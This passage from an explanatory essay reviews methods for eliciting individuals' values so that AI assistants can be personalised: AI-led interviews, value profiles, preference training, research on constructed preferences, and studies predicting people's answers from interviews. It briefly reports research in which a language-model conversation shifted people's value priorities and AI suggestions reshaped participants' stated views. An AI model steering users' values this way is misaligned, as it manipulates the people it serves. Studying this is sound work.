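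Because models of that period handled very long prompts poorly, the model received only the last 5,000 characters of the conversation each time, along with a set of running notes. After the remark about New Hampshire, the notes described the person as outdoorsy, with "potentially a lot of time spent outdoors." This was an interpretation, and a wrong one could influence every later follow-up question.

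The interviewer asked an average of 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in the script. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each and the interviewer about 5,400. In a pilot study, the research team judged that the interviewer's transcripts compared well with those of human interviewers.

A published excerpt shows that such an interviewer can respond sympathetically and still miss a chance to learn what someone values. When a participant describes a lonely childhood, the interviewer sympathizes and asks which people or events mattered in high school. The participant mentions years of untreated depression and says that a Pink Floyd album helped because "I felt understood by that music." The interviewer acknowledges that this was a hard time and asks about college. Moving on is reasonable when the interview has to cover a life story in two hours, but someone trying to learn this person's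 values would have asked about feeling understood.

Later systems keep similar limits on the model. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes one in which researchers write all the main questions, and separate agents (language models with their own instructions) decide whether a question still needs asking, reword it if necessary and write follow-up questions. The paper limits the AI this way because researchers should be able to justify the main questions on theoretical and ethical grounds. *AInterviewer* (2026) distinguishes a rewording that only adds a transition from one that puts the person's earlier answers into the question. The second kind makes the conversation more natural, but it also makes answers harder to compare because people are no longer answering quite the same question. *GuideLLM* (2025) applies the same general approach to McAdams's interview, turning each topic into a prompt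 for a language model.

### An early test of model-led questioning

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a few minutes of questions from a model could reveal more than labels or a written description. They called their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). It is "generative" because the model writes its own questions, and "active" because it chooses each one based on the earlier answers.

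They describe the aim as minimizing

α × C + β × A

where C is the cost to the user in time and effort, A is how far the model's predictions differ from the user's own judgments, and α and β set the relative importance of the two. In the experiment they gave everyone five minutes and compared how well the model predicted the user's judgments.

Each of the 388 participants worked in one of three domains. The model had to predict which online articles the participant would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. The email task has no obvious connection with values, but people's requirements for software are also personal and full of exceptions.

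GPT-4 either invented cases for the participant to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article domain, two more groups labelled existing articles. The computer picked one group's articles at random and the other's to cover a wide range of subjects. Each combination of method and domain had 20 to 30 participants.

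Afterwards, GPT-4 read what the person had written and estimated how likely she was to say yes to each of a set of new cases. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. The researchers recalculated this score for every minute of the session and measured the area under the curve of improvement, so a method did better if it was informative early.

In all three domains, GATE did better than asking nothing, although for email addresses only the invented cases produced a significant gain. It also beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. For articles, open-ended questions were significantly better than either way of labelling. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

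In the moral domain, GATE was significantly better than asking nothing, but not significantly better than letting people write a paragraph. With so few people per method, the study could easily have missed a real advantage, so the result doesn't show that questions are useless for moral views. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that matters most for Joan and Farid. Five minutes on stealing bread is also much shorter and narrower than a two-hour life story. The most consistent improvement over written paragraphs came from yes-or-no questions, which seem the least likely of the three to draw out a story.

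Participants could answer at any length, however, and some gave reasons and limits without being asked. In an invented case about taking bread from a large corporation, one participant had no problem with stealing it to feed a family but would object to stealing it to get back at the corporation. Recording the answer as "yes" would have lost that distinction. Concrete cases can also reveal exceptions that people forget when they describe their rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

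Researchers have since tried to get models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to start with broad questions and move on to details, much as a human interviewer would. Asking good questions matters because users seldom volunteer what an assistant needs to know. In a summarization task in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models' success rates were often near 100% when the user commented freely on their drafts, but far lower when the user only answered questions. The paper notes that real users rarely comment so freely.

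Users don't always welcome questions either. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), American participants often preferred getting a direct answer to being asked a question. They were most receptive to follow-up questions when a message asked for advice, described a dilemma, or came from creative work or research. So Joan might well accept a follow-up question to a message about her mother but be annoyed by one when she asks for a recipe.

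Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions had changed people's judgments. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found, in an experiment with 200 adults, that a short conversation with a language model temporarily shifted participants' value priorities. Some researchers also build dialogue systems to help people form their values.

### From a transcript to an assistant

The simplest way to use an interview is to put the whole transcript in the assistant's prompt, as Park and colleagues did to build their simulated respondents. Joan's exception about the last winter would stay in her own words, next to the story that explains it. But the model would have to find the right passage for every request, and it would receive everything Joan said about her uncle even when she only wanted help with a spreadsheet. The models in *PairPref* also often followed a stored preference in the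 wrong circumstances, so having the exception in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

A developer can instead condense the material into a value profile. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values behind them in plain text. A second model then used only that description to predict the person's other ratings. To find out how much information the description kept, the researchers compared the second model's prediction error, or loss, when it had no information about the person, when it had the description, and when it had the original ratings:

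share kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

If the losses were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would keep 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. On the four large datasets in the study, the best profiles kept more than 70%. They were also more informative than demographic facts on most of the datasets, but not for political opinions, which party affiliation strongly predicted.

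These profiles came from ratings, so the result doesn't show that a summary of an interview would keep 70% of the useful information in it. Sorensen and colleagues say that a developer could ask people for their values directly, but they didn't test this. For American opinion questions and for ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, the researchers also sorted everyone into eight groups, gave each group one shared profile, and predicted people's ratings about as well as with individual profiles. A model could therefore do well on such tests by recognizing what type of person Joan is, without learning anything specific to her.

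A written profile has the advantage that its subject can read it and object. In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants complained when the AI overemphasized passing remarks, missed cultural nuances or used stock characters. Joan could spot such a mistake much more easily in a paragraph than in a set of numerical weights.

### One story, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to turn Joan's story about her grandmother into training data. She starts with the transcript, which includes the uncle, the window and the last winter. From this she writes:

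> Joan wants an old person to keep running her own daily life, even at some risk of injury, as long as that person understands the risk. Joan makes an exception when the person no longer knows where she is and would be alone.

At this step, the researcher is interpreting what Joan said. Joan never mentioned injury or understanding a risk. Perhaps she objected only to how her uncle treated her grandmother, and would gladly have her mother move in if her mother had her own kitchen. The story fits both readings, but they call for different advice. The researcher should therefore read the statement back to Joan, let her correct it and keep the original passage attached to it.

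Next, the researcher invents a request and two replies. In the request, Joan's mother has left the stove on twice this month, and Joan's brother thinks it's time for a care home. The first reply suggests an automatic shut-off, a memory check with the doctor and a talk with her mother about what she wants. The second explains how to choose a home and break the news. The researcher labels the first reply as preferred.

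From that pair alone, a model might learn that Joan always opposes a move. So the researcher writes another pair in which the mother has walked out at three in the morning and couldn't say what street she was on. The preferred reply arranges for somebody to stay with her at night and discusses a move, while the rejected one recommends a door alarm and leaves her alone. The two replies in each pair should be similar in length and tone, or the model may learn to prefer a certain length or tone instead.

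These labels are the researcher's predictions about Joan, although they look like the ones she produces when she chooses between replies. An easy way to check them would be to ask her to judge a few of the pairs herself. This would also be a sensible way to combine the two methods, because the researcher can use the interview to decide which circumstances to vary and then learn from Joan's choices whether that understanding of her was right.

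### Training on the pairs

A developer can train an assistant on such pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but bases a response's reward on how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was. Training makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

One interview would yield few pairs, so researchers have tried to share the training among users. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews and survey answers, so that it learned how to get from a transcript to an answer before reading a new person's transcript. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, from November 2026, trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's questionnaire, and users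 share these adapters. A language model writes the training pairs, each with one reply that strongly expresses the value and one that doesn't. The user's questionnaire scores then determine which adapters are switched on.

For each request, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the value's importance to the user, compared with her average, and picks the two values with the highest results. Joan's importance scores might be 1.1 for self-direction, 0.9 for excitement and 0.5 for caring for people close to her. If she makes a request about her mother, the model might rate self-direction and care as 1 and excitement as 0, which gives results of 1.1, 0.5 and 0. The assistant would then emphasize self-direction and care and ignore her taste for excitement. The prompt also names relevant values that matter less to her than average, so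 the model gives them less weight.

The researchers tested this on invented dilemmas, using the questionnaire scores of 152 real people selected from 959 for variety. They measured how closely the values expressed in a response matched the person's own ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.13 with no information about the person, 0.29 with the complete profile in the prompt, 0.37 with only the selected values, and 0.52 with the selected values and the adapters. The match was worst for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the model's ordinary training favors caring and cautious answers. The responses with the closest match were also somewhat less well reasoned. Ratings of their reasoning fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5 when a language model judged them, and from 4.1 to 3.9 when people did.

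A language model also judged which values the responses expressed, and human readers saw a much smaller effect. When the prompt named the selected values, readers rated their presence at 4.62 on a six-point scale, against 4.44 for ordinary responses. The readers did not compare responses from the version with adapters. The researchers defined success as agreement with the questionnaire, so they did not test whether people preferred advice that matched their own profile.

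Those scores can't capture Joan's exception. Her rating for self-direction would be the same whether or not her mother still knew where she was at night. The researchers say their method could also use values that people describe for themselves, which might include such limits. They tested it only with the questionnaire.

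## The case that values take shape while people are questioned

Joan's exception about the last winter may not have existed until the interviewer asked whether the move was ever the right thing. She had memories of her grandmother and a general attachment to independence, but perhaps she had never combined them into a rule about when an old person should stop living alone. In that case, the interviewer gave Joan a reason to work out a rule rather than uncovering one she already had. Another question, such as what her uncle gave up that year, might have led her to a different rule.

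Collecting choices instead of stories doesn't avoid this problem, because choosing between two replies also makes Joan weigh things she may never have weighed before. The psychologists who first argued that people construct their preferences relied on experiments in which people chose between options and put prices on them.

### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. In one pair, Bet A gave 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances in 36 of losing 150. Bet B gave 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance in 36 of losing 100. On average the two bets paid almost the same:

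Bet A: (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

Bet B: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 points

In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose between the same two bets three times and picked Bet B every time. He then named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet if he owned it, again three times. He asked 400 points for Bet B each time, and 500, 650 and 550 for Bet A. He showed a preference reversal, preferring Bet B when he chose but valuing Bet A more when he set a price.

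He was not unusual. In the first of the three experiments, 173 students chose between imaginary bets, did other work for about an hour and then priced the bets. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 73% of them later put a higher price on the riskier one. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have produced many reversals in the other direction, and 83% of the students never made one. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. In the third experiment, 14 students received long individual instructions and played for real money, and 11 of them still reversed at least some of the time.

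The answers differ because people approach the two tasks differently. Someone pricing Bet A starts from the 1,600 points and adjusts downward for the poor odds, usually not far enough. Someone pricing Bet B starts from 400 and hardly needs to adjust. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. The student was quite consistent within each task, and there is no more reason to treat one set of answers as his real preference than the other.

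Economists tried hard to make the effect disappear, as Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it with an experiment that addressed 13 possible flaws in the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them, but only in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Joan will probably decide only once or twice where her mother should live, and she will never find out how the alternative would have gone.

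The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Choosing encourages people to go by whatever matters most, which is easy to justify, whereas filling in a figure forces them to make a trade-off. Similarly, Joan might choose a safer care plan over a cheaper one, then name an amount she would pay for the extra safety that is less than the difference in price. A developer who recorded only one of these answers would misjudge how she weighs safety against money.

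Assistants also learn from different kinds of answers. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, as a price values a single bet, while a pairwise comparison is a choice between two replies. In *PRISM-X*, participants' own ratings and rankings often disagreed about their favourite model. Some of that disagreement is surely ordinary inconsistency, but a developer who mixes the two kinds of data shouldn't assume they measure the same thing.

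### What people bring to a question

Slovic thinks the research best fits the view that people form their values as they are questioned, at least for choices that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar. For such choices, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare a survey designer to an architect who helps build a value people can defend, rather than an archaeologist who digs one up. Values might instead be something people report with some error, like a body temperature, or know directly, like the multiplication table. In a joke Slovic quotes, a baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them" represents the first view, while an umpire who calls them as he sees them and one who calls them as they are represent the other two.

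The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, describes a range of possible answers to the question in its title. At one end, people have a well-formed opinion about nearly anything a researcher might ask, so the researcher only has to ask clearly. In a 1980 chapter, *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein say that those who study values take this on faith and therefore treat their questions as neutral tools. At the other end, people have a few basic values and must work out from them what they want in a particular case. In between, people have stable views about parts of an issue but haven't put the parts together.

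One person can be at different points on this range for different questions. Farid has always assumed that his mother would move in with him, so if asked whether she should, he may answer at once and give the same answer next month. But he might have no answer ready if asked whether she should still live with him once she needs lifting several times a night. Fischhoff makes the general point in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation.

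This claim is more modest than saying that questioning creates values. The experiments with bets and road safety show that people form *preferences* as they answer, but the students may already have had a settled liking for money, and the people who weighed up the road programs may already have cared about saving lives. The best version of the view is therefore that Joan brings her basic values to the interview, but nobody, including Joan, can know what they imply for her mother until she has thought it through. How someone questions her affects how she thinks it through.

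A person may also have an answer and fail to think of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had people list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. The participants consistently left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as personally relevant, and they considered the ones they had missed almost as important as those they had listed. An interviewer who asks only open questions will therefore miss a lot. But if the interviewer offers suggestions, it's hard to tell whether Joan is recognizing a concern she already had or adopting one because it sounds sensible.

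### Interviews with two authors

Oral historians reached a similar conclusion, which they usually call "shared authority" after Michael Frisch's 1990 essay collection *A Shared Authority*. The interviewer chooses most of the questions and knows the historical background, while the narrator has lived through the events and has her own interpretation of them. Both therefore have some authority over the interview, and both are its authors. Frisch later objected to the popular phrase "sharing authority" because it suggests that the historian owns the authority and can give some away. In his view, the authority is already shared, whether or not the historian acknowledges it.

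On this account, the interviewer helped shape Joan's story about the window by asking for it. The story can still be true, but a developer should keep the questions along with the answers. "Joan would accept a move if her mother no longer knew where she was at night" should be interpreted differently depending on whether Joan volunteered it or said it just after the interviewer described three old people who wandered into traffic.

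Many oral history programs also send narrators the transcript before it goes into an archive. Narrators correct names and dates, add what they forgot and ask to remove or restrict passages they regret. Some rewrite their spoken answers as formal prose. An archive may keep the original recording as well, because the revised transcript records what the narrator was willing to stand by after reading it rather than what she said in the interview.

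Few people would carefully check the transcript of a two-hour interview, so an assistant's user needs something shorter. Joan could check a one-paragraph value profile in a minute, but it would be somebody's interpretation of what she said, so she should also see the transcript passage behind each statement.

### Systems that help people form a view

A few researchers have built AI systems on the assumption that users don't yet know exactly what they want. One such system is Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). It sorts many examples of an AI agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the user a typical example from each. The user says what is good or bad about each one. A language model then infers which features the user may be judging by and suggests others she might consider. She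 explains why these do or don't matter, and if her view has changed, she judges the examples again.

The system next looks for the example about which it is least certain, using

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability the model gives to that label. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9, so the system asks about that example instead. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples. It serves as a personalized reward model without any further training.

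In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent was being respectful as it picked apples on a small grid where each of four agents owned an orchard. They based their judgments on 12 different features in total, and only two people used exactly the same set. The system's judgments matched theirs 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that had people judge and explain examples without the reflective dialogue. These figures give the two labels equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person also reached 59%.

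In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Reflection again improved accuracy, from 53% to 65%, but the small networks reached 79%. The dialogue needed only six examples but took participants about 18 minutes, whereas 30 labels would have taken around seven minutes at the speed they labelled. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already old, so a current model would probably do better.

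The result is also hard to interpret because participants supplied the test labels straight after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Only the reflective version had access to that conversation, so part of its advantage may come from having helped to form the standard it was tested on. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences would expect this, but it means the accuracy figures can't show whether the system clarified people's views or just influenced them.

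Moral Graph Elicitation, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, uses a chatbot to interview people about a specific request to an AI, such as one for advice about an abortion. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open for practical reasons, but whether it allows for an intimate conversation might be one of her values. For Joan, whether a plumber can fit the grab rails this week is a practical matter, while whether her mother still decides how to spend her own day is a value.

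The interview produces a "values card," which describes what the person considers important in that situation. A label such as "pro-choice" or "freedom" is too vague for a card. A usable criterion would be whether a reply helps the woman make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Because each card is tied to a particular situation, it could record an exception like Joan's better than a questionnaire score can.

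In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and participants said they left with a better idea of what was important to them. The process also had them compare other people's values, so the figure doesn't measure the interview alone. A person might feel clearer because she had discovered what she thought, or because a fluent chatbot had suggested a well-phrased answer.

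### Inspecting an AI's account of one's values

*AI and My Values* shows how people react when they can examine an AI's account of them in detail. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, had chatted with a bot called Day. Yun and colleagues had instructed it to talk like a curious friend but had not told it to find out people's values. In an interview afterwards, each person explored a map of the topics and feelings that a language model had found in the chats, with the messages behind each one. For each of five questions, participants then rated how much four answers sounded like them. One answer came from a model that had their chats, one from a model that had their questionnaire scores, one from a model told to express random values, and one from a model told to express the opposite of their own values. Finally, they compared charts of their values without knowing which came from the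 questionnaire and which from the AI, and read the AI's reasoning.

The participants accepted much of what they were shown. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, and several noticed connections they hadn't made themselves. On questions that participants had written, they rated the answers based on their chats 4.83 out of 6 on average, and the deliberately opposite answers 2.27. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

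Participants were less willing to accept that the map showed the whole person. One pointed out that someone who talks about her job all the time will seem to care about nothing else. When the questionnaire chart and the AI's chart appeared side by side, 75% chose the questionnaire. Among those who preferred the AI's chart, one had misread some of the questions, and another thought Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale.

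Disputes over single items are more revealing. One man had given caring for nature the highest score, while the AI gave it 2 out of 6, and he was surprised that it hadn't inferred this value from his interest in meditation. A woman in a similar position decided that the AI had a point, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Another man had scored his country's security at 5. The AI gave it 2, apparently because the subject had never come up, and, answering as him, explained that it wasn't something he thought about. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as a case of people trusting a machine too readily. The woman may have learned something about herself, while the second man probably talked himself out of a view because an explanation sounded good, but their reactions look much the same to an observer.

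### Helping someone reflect without steering them

If questioning always affects the answer, an interviewer can't promise to have no influence. Slovic describes the same problem in medicine, citing the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors help construct their patients' preferences when they explain treatments. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rule for when a doctor has gone too far.

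After the third betting experiment, the researchers interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how their answers could lose them points, and two refused. In the transcript, Lichtenstein shows the student who preferred Bet B how he could lose points. She sells him Bet A for his price of 550, lets him swap it for Bet B, and buys that back for 401. She is now 149 points ahead, although no one has played a bet, and she could repeat the trades indefinitely. The student understands. He considers cutting his price for Bet A to 399, but only "to make myself look rational," and says it wouldn't be his true price. He still says he would be happier playing Bet B.

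Lichtenstein helped him reflect when she showed him a contradiction he hadn't noticed. But when she told him what number would remove it, she was close to supplying the answer. If he had agreed to 399, his answers would have been consistent, but the researchers would have recorded a price he didn't believe in.

One way to tell the difference is to wait. If Joan reaches the same conclusion a week later, without being reminded of what she said, the conversation is less likely to have produced it. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people made a decision returned to where they started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. In another research team's experiment with a language model, the shift in people's value priorities was also temporary. An assistant that stored Joan's answers an hour after such a conversation might keep a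 view she no longer held. But a stable answer can still depend on the question. The student gave contradictory answers three times in a row, so after waiting, a researcher should also ask in a different form, for instance by having Joan judge two concrete care plans instead of stating a rule. A changed answer doesn't always count against the interview, since Joan may have learned more about her mother's health in the meantime.

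Another check is to have Joan review the result and say whether she endorses it. Unlike a delay or a second questionnaire, this lets her reject it. The man who gave up his view on national security shows the weakness of this check, and people sometimes even defend choices they never made. A researcher can make the review more demanding by mixing in a few false statements about her, much as Yun and colleagues mixed in opposite answers. If Joan approves the false statements as readily as the real ones, her approval means little. But some participants in that study liked both the matching and the opposite answer to a question, and one explained that the two weren't contradictory. People can hold competing values, so approving an opposite statement isn't always careless.

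The most demanding check is to use different interviewers. One could begin with what Joan's mother would lose by moving, and another with what she would risk by staying. If both interviews arrive at the exception about wandering at night, that exception probably comes more from Joan than from either interviewer. Using two language models as the interviewers would be a weaker check than it seems, because models share many leanings, such as the secular one that Zhang and colleagues found. If the interviews lead to different conclusions, a developer may still find the same concerns in both, such as her mother's dignity and nighttime safety. The assistant could then store those concerns and ask Joan again when the decision comes up.

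## Whether an interview predicts what a person will choose

If Joan's assistant could predict her answers from her interview, it wouldn't need to ask her again. Researchers test this by counting how often a simulated respondent gives the same answers as the real person. The percentage means little by itself. If nine people in ten want their mother to wear a fall alarm, a model with no information about Joan has a 90% chance of predicting her answer correctly by saying yes.

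Two measures help in judging how well an interview predicts a person's choices. The majority baseline is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. If predictions from an interview are no more accurate than that, the interview has added nothing useful about the individual. Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked again later. If Joan changes her own answer within a fortnight, a wrong prediction shouldn't be attributed to the transcript.

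### Survey answers, personality and games for money

The best evidence in favor of interviews comes from Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and opinions, took a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant. The researchers varied the information it received about the person but always withheld the answers it had to predict.

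| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts, such as age, race and politics, added about one point to the majority baseline, while the interview added ten. An earlier version of the study had a headline figure of 85%, which was the model's accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest agreement. That ratio makes any method look good. By the same arithmetic, the majority baseline scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%. It is more informative to ask how far the interview moved the prediction from the majority baseline towards the participants' own consistency:

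(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 / 20.2 = 50%

With the interview and the survey together, the figure is 67%.

The model also seems to have learned about individuals and not just types of people. When it had only demographic facts, it gave the same answer as a model with no information 75% of the time and the same answer as the real person 61% of the time. When it had the interview and survey answers, it matched the model with no information 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

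The interview led to better predictions about people's background, work, religion, class and well-being, while the survey led to better predictions about their attitudes, which are closer to values. The survey did better on attitudes partly because the survey group's information came from the same questionnaire as the test. Still, a developer who only wants to predict Joan's opinions might reasonably start with a questionnaire.

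The interview also improved personality predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual scores on five traits rose from 0.73 with demographic facts to 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with both, compared with 0.95 for the retest. This correlation compares the five traits within each person, so a model can get a high correlation just by knowing that most people call themselves more agreeable than anxious. With demographic facts, the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. With the interview, it fell to 0.57.

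The interview did not improve predictions of how people played the five games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across the games was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so they were stable enough to be predicted more accurately than the model managed. Its predictions leaned too far towards the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. For example, a two-hour interview with Farid about what sons owe their mothers might not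 show how many nights a week he would get up to help his own.

### Twenty-five dilemmas

Su and colleagues tested something closer to Joan's and Farid's problem. Their AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions about topics such as their fears, their relationships and times when their values had conflicted. It then asked three to five follow-up questions based on each person's written answers. The interview took about an hour. Afterwards, the participants responded to 25 short dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

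GPT-5 predicted a person's choices correctly 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. The majority baseline was 40.7%. Leaving out the follow-up questions or replacing the transcript with a summary made little difference. The data are consistent with the full transcript improving GPT-5's accuracy by about four percentage points, but not by ten.

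Such a prediction can fail because the transcript lacks the relevant information, or because the model overlooks it, fails to combine passages from different parts of the interview, or draws the wrong conclusion. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted 453 wrong predictions into these categories. Using the transcript, the person's real answer and GPT-5's reasoning, it first judged whether any passage would make a careful reader favor one option over the others. It found no such passage in 85% of cases. It attributed 3.8% of the errors to overlooked passages, 4.4% to a failure to combine passages and 6.8% to bad reasoning.

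In most of that 85%, the transcript contained something related, usually a general disposition. If Joan had said only that independence matters to her, that would be relevant to her mother's situation but wouldn't show whether she would rather pay for a night carer or have her mother move in.

The first auditor found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions, but for only 15% of the wrong ones. It knew the right answers, however, which makes hints of them easy to find afterwards. The researchers therefore ran a second audit, in which the model saw only the transcripts and questions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of all 782 combinations of a participant and a multiple-choice dilemma. GPT-5 was correct on 43.1% of the combinations with evidence and 41.0% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

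The evidence was also a poor guide. Where the auditor found some, the option that evidence favored matched the person's own answer 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. Predicting from the transcripts would therefore have been less accurate than ignoring them and guessing the most common answer.

Only nine of the 782 combinations came with an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Joan's exception for an old person who no longer knows where she is at night would be a statement of this kind. GPT-5 was right in four of the nine cases, but nine cases are too few to show whether such statements help.

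These audits are limited because no human checked the auditing model's judgments about the evidence. A second model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, agreed with the first in 81% of the combinations about whether relevant evidence existed, and it attributed even more of the errors to missing evidence. But two language models may miss the same things, such as a telling remark that a person's sister might notice. The participants were also a narrow group. Thirty-six of the 46 were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through campus networks and online media.

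The study's biggest gap is that nobody answered the dilemmas twice, so it has no measure of test-retest agreement. Five pairs of questions did pose the same trade-off, such as a smaller reward now against a larger one later, in two forms. Participants took the same position in both forms only 33% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may be sensible, because different circumstances can justify different answers. But if people's answers to these dilemmas are that unstable, 40% may be close to the best any model could do.

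### Richer answers without better predictions

Neither of the two studies that tested whether follow-up questions improve predictions found that they do, although such questions are supposed to be the main advantage of an interview over a questionnaire. In the smaller test, 26 of Su and colleagues' participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, including one about a rule they usually follow and a time they broke it. GPT-5's accuracy was 39.4% with the fixed questions and 40.2% with those the AI interviewer had tailored to each person.

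*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger test, on homeowners' views about replacing windows and doors. Those views are very different from values, but the design is good. The researchers randomly assigned 139 people to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions and 154 to fixed questions on the same topics. They recruited another 24 people separately for interviews with professional human interviewers.

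The follow-up questions produced more material. People spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes with the AI interviewer and 4.3 minutes with the fixed questions, and they covered more themes with the AI interviewer in three of the four parts of the interview. They spoke longest with a human, 11.3 minutes, but covered fewer themes than with the AI interviewer, usually in no greater depth. They sounded more positive, energetic and assertive with a human, however. With a budget of about $5,000 for each method, the AI interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, the fixed questions 188 and the human interviews 109. Most of the AI interviewer's advantage over humans came from its lower price, because 24 AI interviews and 24 human interviews each revealed about 110 needs.

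Deng and colleagues then had a Gemini model predict how each participant in the two larger groups had rated the company's advertisements, which the interviews hadn't mentioned. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit, so a prediction one point off on the five-point scale scores 75%. With the interview in the prompt, the model scored 74.3% for people who had answered follow-up questions and 74.2% for people who had answered only fixed ones. With demographic facts alone, it scored 73.1% and 72.6%, respectively. The interviews may not account for all of this small improvement, because the prompts that contained them also included questionnaires about shopping attitudes.

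The researchers didn't make predictions from the human interviews because there were too few. In a pilot for Park and colleagues' study, transcripts from human and AI interviewers worked about equally well for prediction. So there is no sign yet that paying for human interviewers would help a developer predict people's answers, though some people might prefer a human because they feel more at ease with one.

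Showing the model how the participant had rated and explained a similar advertisement was a much simpler addition than the interview and helped more, raising accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7%. But it didn't significantly improve predictions of how people ranked marketing claims. Even when the model could read a participant's explanation of the rating it had to predict, its accuracy reached only 81.5%. The simulated respondents also reasoned more deliberately than the real people, who tended to react to whatever caught their eye.

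A large amount of personal data doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated respondents from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. On a measure that gives partial credit, simulated respondents with the full set of answers scored 0.748. Versions with only demographic facts scored 0.746, versions with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

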